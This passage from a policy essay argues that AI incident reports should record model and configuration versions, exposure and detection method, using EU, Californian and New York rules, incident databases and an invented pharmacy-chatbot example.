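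The number of reports under the code will also differ from the number of incidents. A company has to update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. An incident that takes 18 weeks to resolve would produce at least six reports: the initial one, four updates and the final one. But a company may also add similar incidents to the report on the first, so one report could cover 40 incidents in three versions. The draft form for high-risk systems has a box for marking a report as initial, follow-up or final. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says one would expect such a field in the template for general-purpose models too. A permanent incident number and a count of incidents for each version would solve both problems.

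When Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed the field in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* in July 2025, California and New York were still considering bills. Both states have since passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 has no field for the model's version, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely.

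These two laws cover events too rare to give a meaningful rate. If a chatbot encouraged one user to commit suicide, the incident would probably not qualify under SB 53, whose threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The version still matters for a single catastrophic incident, because the authorities need to know whether the same configuration is running elsewhere. From 2027, California's office must publish anonymized and aggregated information each year, but it can't break that information down by version unless it asks developers for more than the law lists.

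China has required reports since 2023, but mainly about illegal content. Few companies have explained how they will meet the newer duties. In November 2025, three months after the EU reporting duty for general-purpose models began, the Future of Life Institute found no public information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Incidents, issues and variants

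The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports that volunteers and editors have assembled, largely from the news. Its editors originally accepted only events in which an AI system had allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. By 2022 they had a backlog of reports that didn't fit, so *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced two more categories.

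- An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.
- An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected yet. One example is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image recognition, at a time when nobody was known to have exploited it.
- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

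The editors needed variants because they expected generative AI to produce far more incidents than they could list separately. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share the same faults. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 conversations would cause 5,000 nearly identical incidents a week in a chatbot with 500 million weekly conversations. Listing each one would make other incidents hard to find in the database, which had just over 400 incidents at the end of 2022.

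Because of this grouping, the number of incidents in the database measures how many different failures people have noticed rather than how often AI systems fail. A fault that harmed one person and a fault that harmed 5,000 can each count as one incident.

The definition of a variant also leaves unclear how to classify a failure that recurs after an update. Suppose version 3 of a chatbot gives dangerous advice 1,000 times and version 4 gives the same advice 4,000 times. If the editors regard both versions as the same system, version 4's failures become variants of an incident first recorded under version 3, and anyone who searches for new incidents will conclude that version 4 had none. If they regard the versions as different systems, one fault appears as two unrelated incidents. It would be better to keep one entry for the fault that lists the number of events and the exposure for each version.

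Issues need version information too. A weakness that researchers find in version 3 may be gone in version 4, or may cause harm for the first time in that version. Unless the entry names the version tested, nobody can tell whether a later incident resulted from a failure to fix a known problem.

### What the MIT tracker shows about trends

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity of harm, level of risk under the AI Act, cause, general subject and narrower subject. Sorting them by hand would take a very long time. The tracker can show whether fraud makes up a larger share of reported incidents than it did two years ago, or which kinds of harm tend to be severe. This helps people decide what to investigate.

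It can't show whether AI systems are becoming safer, because it has no exposure data and none of its five classifications records the system's version. Most of the leading contributors to the underlying database come from civil society, as Wei and Heim point out, so the selection of incidents partly reflects what those groups look for.

Small changes in a category may come from the classifier. When MIT ran each model three times on the same ten incidents, the most consistent model, Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, while the least consistent, Haiku 4.5, did so 69% of the time. With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the human consensus on the AI Act's risk levels less often than chance would predict. With revised instructions, Opus 4.6 matched the level of agreement between the two human reviewers, but the team had developed those instructions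 on the same ten incidents, so the result is probably too favorable. The team plans to keep a separate set of incidents for checking.

Anyone using the tracker should therefore trust a large change in the mix of reported harms more than a small one, and shouldn't use it to compare one model with the next.

### Proposals for better reporting systems

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes combining incident reports from three sources. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists would have a simple way to report what they saw. The proposal warns that "[i]nconsistent data creates meaningless data." In healthcare, voluntary reporting left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

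CSET proposes that a central authority set a minimum list of information for every report, which individual agencies can then extend for their own fields. It also recommends an independent board to investigate serious incidents and suggests collecting technical details automatically, but it leaves the exact contents of a report to later work. A configuration identifier would be a natural item to collect automatically, because software can attach it without anyone needing to remember which version was running.

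Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems by seven choices, such as who reports, whether reporting is mandatory, whether near misses count and what happens after a report is made. None of the seven concerns versions, because Wei and Heim deliberately leave operational details aside. They contribute to consistent data mainly by arguing for collecting reports from several groups and connecting the results.

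One example is collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. By one estimate, people report 91% of them to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that someone else already filed.

Overlapping reports are useful as long as analysts can recognize the duplicates. Suppose a developer's own monitoring finds 60 incidents in one version and users report 30, of which 20 are the same incidents. There are 70 known incidents in total. The developer found 20 of the 30 that users reported, or two thirds, so if it finds two thirds of all incidents, the true total is about

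60 × 30 / 20 = 90,

and both sources missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. In practice, both are more likely to find the obvious cases, so the true total is probably higher. Without a shared incident number and a version identifier, an analyst might instead add the two counts and get 90 known incidents, 20 of them counted twice. McGregor and colleagues had a similar purpose in mind when they planned an identifier that several incident databases could share.

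### A minimal report

Others can combine an incident report with data from other versions only if it includes six pieces of information, in addition to a description of the harm and a permanent incident number. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, tells a customer who has missed a dose of a blood thinner to take a double dose next time. The customer has a serious bleed but recovers.

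| Field | Entry in the pharmacy's report of 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Configuration identifier | P-118 (model code M-40, system prompt code S-77, no changes to tools or filters since P-117) |
| Time of exposure | Conversation on 9 November at 14:20 UTC. P-118 was in use from 2 to 16 November |
| Other versions known to be affected | P-117, with the same model and an older prompt: 6 cases in 2,000 conversations about missed doses. P-116 and earlier: not checked, conversations deleted |
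| Exposure during the period | 84,000 conversations, of which 2,100 were about missed doses |
| Detection method | One customer complaint. A pharmacist then read all 2,100 conversations and found 6 more cases, none with known harm |
| Status after the fix | New prompt on 16 November sends dosing questions to a pharmacist. No cases in the next 1,500 conversations about missed doses, all read by a pharmacist |

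The exposure entry includes the narrower figure because only a conversation about a missed dose could have led to this incident. Seven cases in 2,100 such conversations is a rate of 333 per 100,000. Dividing by all 84,000 conversations would give 8 per 100,000, and that rate would change with the number of people who asked about unrelated topics such as opening hours.

"Not checked" in the third row is different from "none". If the pharmacy had left the space blank, a later analyst might have counted P-116 as safe.

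The last row shows no cases in 1,500 conversations after the fix. At P-118's rate, there would have been about five, and the chance of none would have been 0.7%, so the fix has almost certainly made the failure rarer. But by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 200 per 100,000, so the pharmacy should update the report as more conversations accumulate.

Suppose a hospital and an insurer use the same model, M-40, with their own prompts. The hospital reports one case in 3,000 conversations about missed doses, and the insurer one in 2,500. Their rates are 33 and 40 per 100,000 conversations, compared with the pharmacy's 333. A regulator might conclude that the pharmacy's prompt made the model up to ten times as dangerous.

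But the hospital and the insurer counted only complaints. The pharmacy received only one complaint, or 48 per 100,000, which is close to the other two rates. The complaint rates therefore give no sign that the pharmacy's prompt was worse. The fault may well lie in the model, and the other two companies have probably missed most of their cases. The regulator should ask them to read their stored conversations, and it should warn other companies that use M-40. It can reach these conclusions only because the reports share a model code and state both the exposure and the detection method.

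When one fault has thousands of cases, the developer can file a single report instead of a separate form for each case. The report can include a row for each affected version and describe a few representative cases in detail.

### Trade secrets

Companies may object that such reports would reveal how their products work. A system prompt can take months to refine, and a list of configurations would show competitors how often a company changes its product. Even hashes don't fully hide short settings, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match.

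The report doesn't need to reveal the contents of a configuration, so confidential identifiers can meet most of this objection.

1. The developer assigns a random code to each layer of a configuration and registers with the regulator what each code stands for.
2. The software attaches the codes to responses, and anyone who reports an incident includes them.
3. The public can see that twelve reports share a model code but can't look up what the code means.
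4. The regulator can look it up, and can also see whether two differently named products contain the same model or filter.

This works only if the same layer has the same code everywhere, so the model's provider has to issue the model code and pass it to its business customers. Competitors could still count how often a code changes. A company could avoid that by publishing only one code for the whole configuration, but outside researchers could not then tell that two versions differed only in their prompts.

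Exposure figures are also commercially sensitive, since they show how many people use a product. The public report could give a range, and the confidential report could give the exact number. With 10 incidents and a range of 1 to 2 million conversations, readers of the public report would know the rate was between 5 and 10 per million, which is often enough to tell whether one version was far worse than another.

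Confidentiality forces outsiders to trust the regulator to analyze the data. If the regulator lacks the staff or the interest, the data will go unused. Giving independent researchers access under a duty of secrecy would reduce this risk.

### Legal liability

The objection about liability is harder to answer. A company that lists other affected versions may create evidence for someone injured by one of them, and it would have to state when it learned of the problem. Its lawyers will probably advise it to write as little as possible. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

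Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed both at learning from incidents and at punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. They suggest that pursuing both aims may require separate systems. A regulator that can punish AI companies could require them to report serious harm, while a separate body collected near misses and promised not to share them for enforcement. If both used the same version codes, analysts could still combine the data.

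Protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. An injured customer should still be able to sue over the pharmacy's advice and obtain the conversation in the usual way. Otherwise a company could make its worst failures harder to challenge by reporting them. Even with this limited protection, companies would still have some reason to stay silent, so naming the affected versions needs to be mandatory for serious incidents.

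### Cost to small firms

A small firm may have no one who can calculate exposure or reconstruct a configuration. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in the 2026 amendments, which extend several simplified requirements for small firms to firms with fewer than 750 employees. The amendments also drop a plan for a binding common template for monitoring products after release. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This change gives companies more flexibility but will probably make their monitoring data harder to combine.

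Most of the six fields take little work once the software records them automatically. Most of the work in the pharmacy's report was having someone read 2,100 conversations, which takes 35 hours at one minute each. That is reasonable after a serious bleed but excessive for a minor error. A firm could instead read a random sample and report its size, or write "complaints only".

A small firm also shouldn't have to find out things that only its provider knows. Under the code of practice, companies should report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what is missing. The same rule would suit small firms if the model's provider supplies its codes automatically and tells its customers when one changes. The pharmacy could then file its first report within days, with the complaint, the dates, the codes and the number of conversations, and add the pharmacist's findings later.
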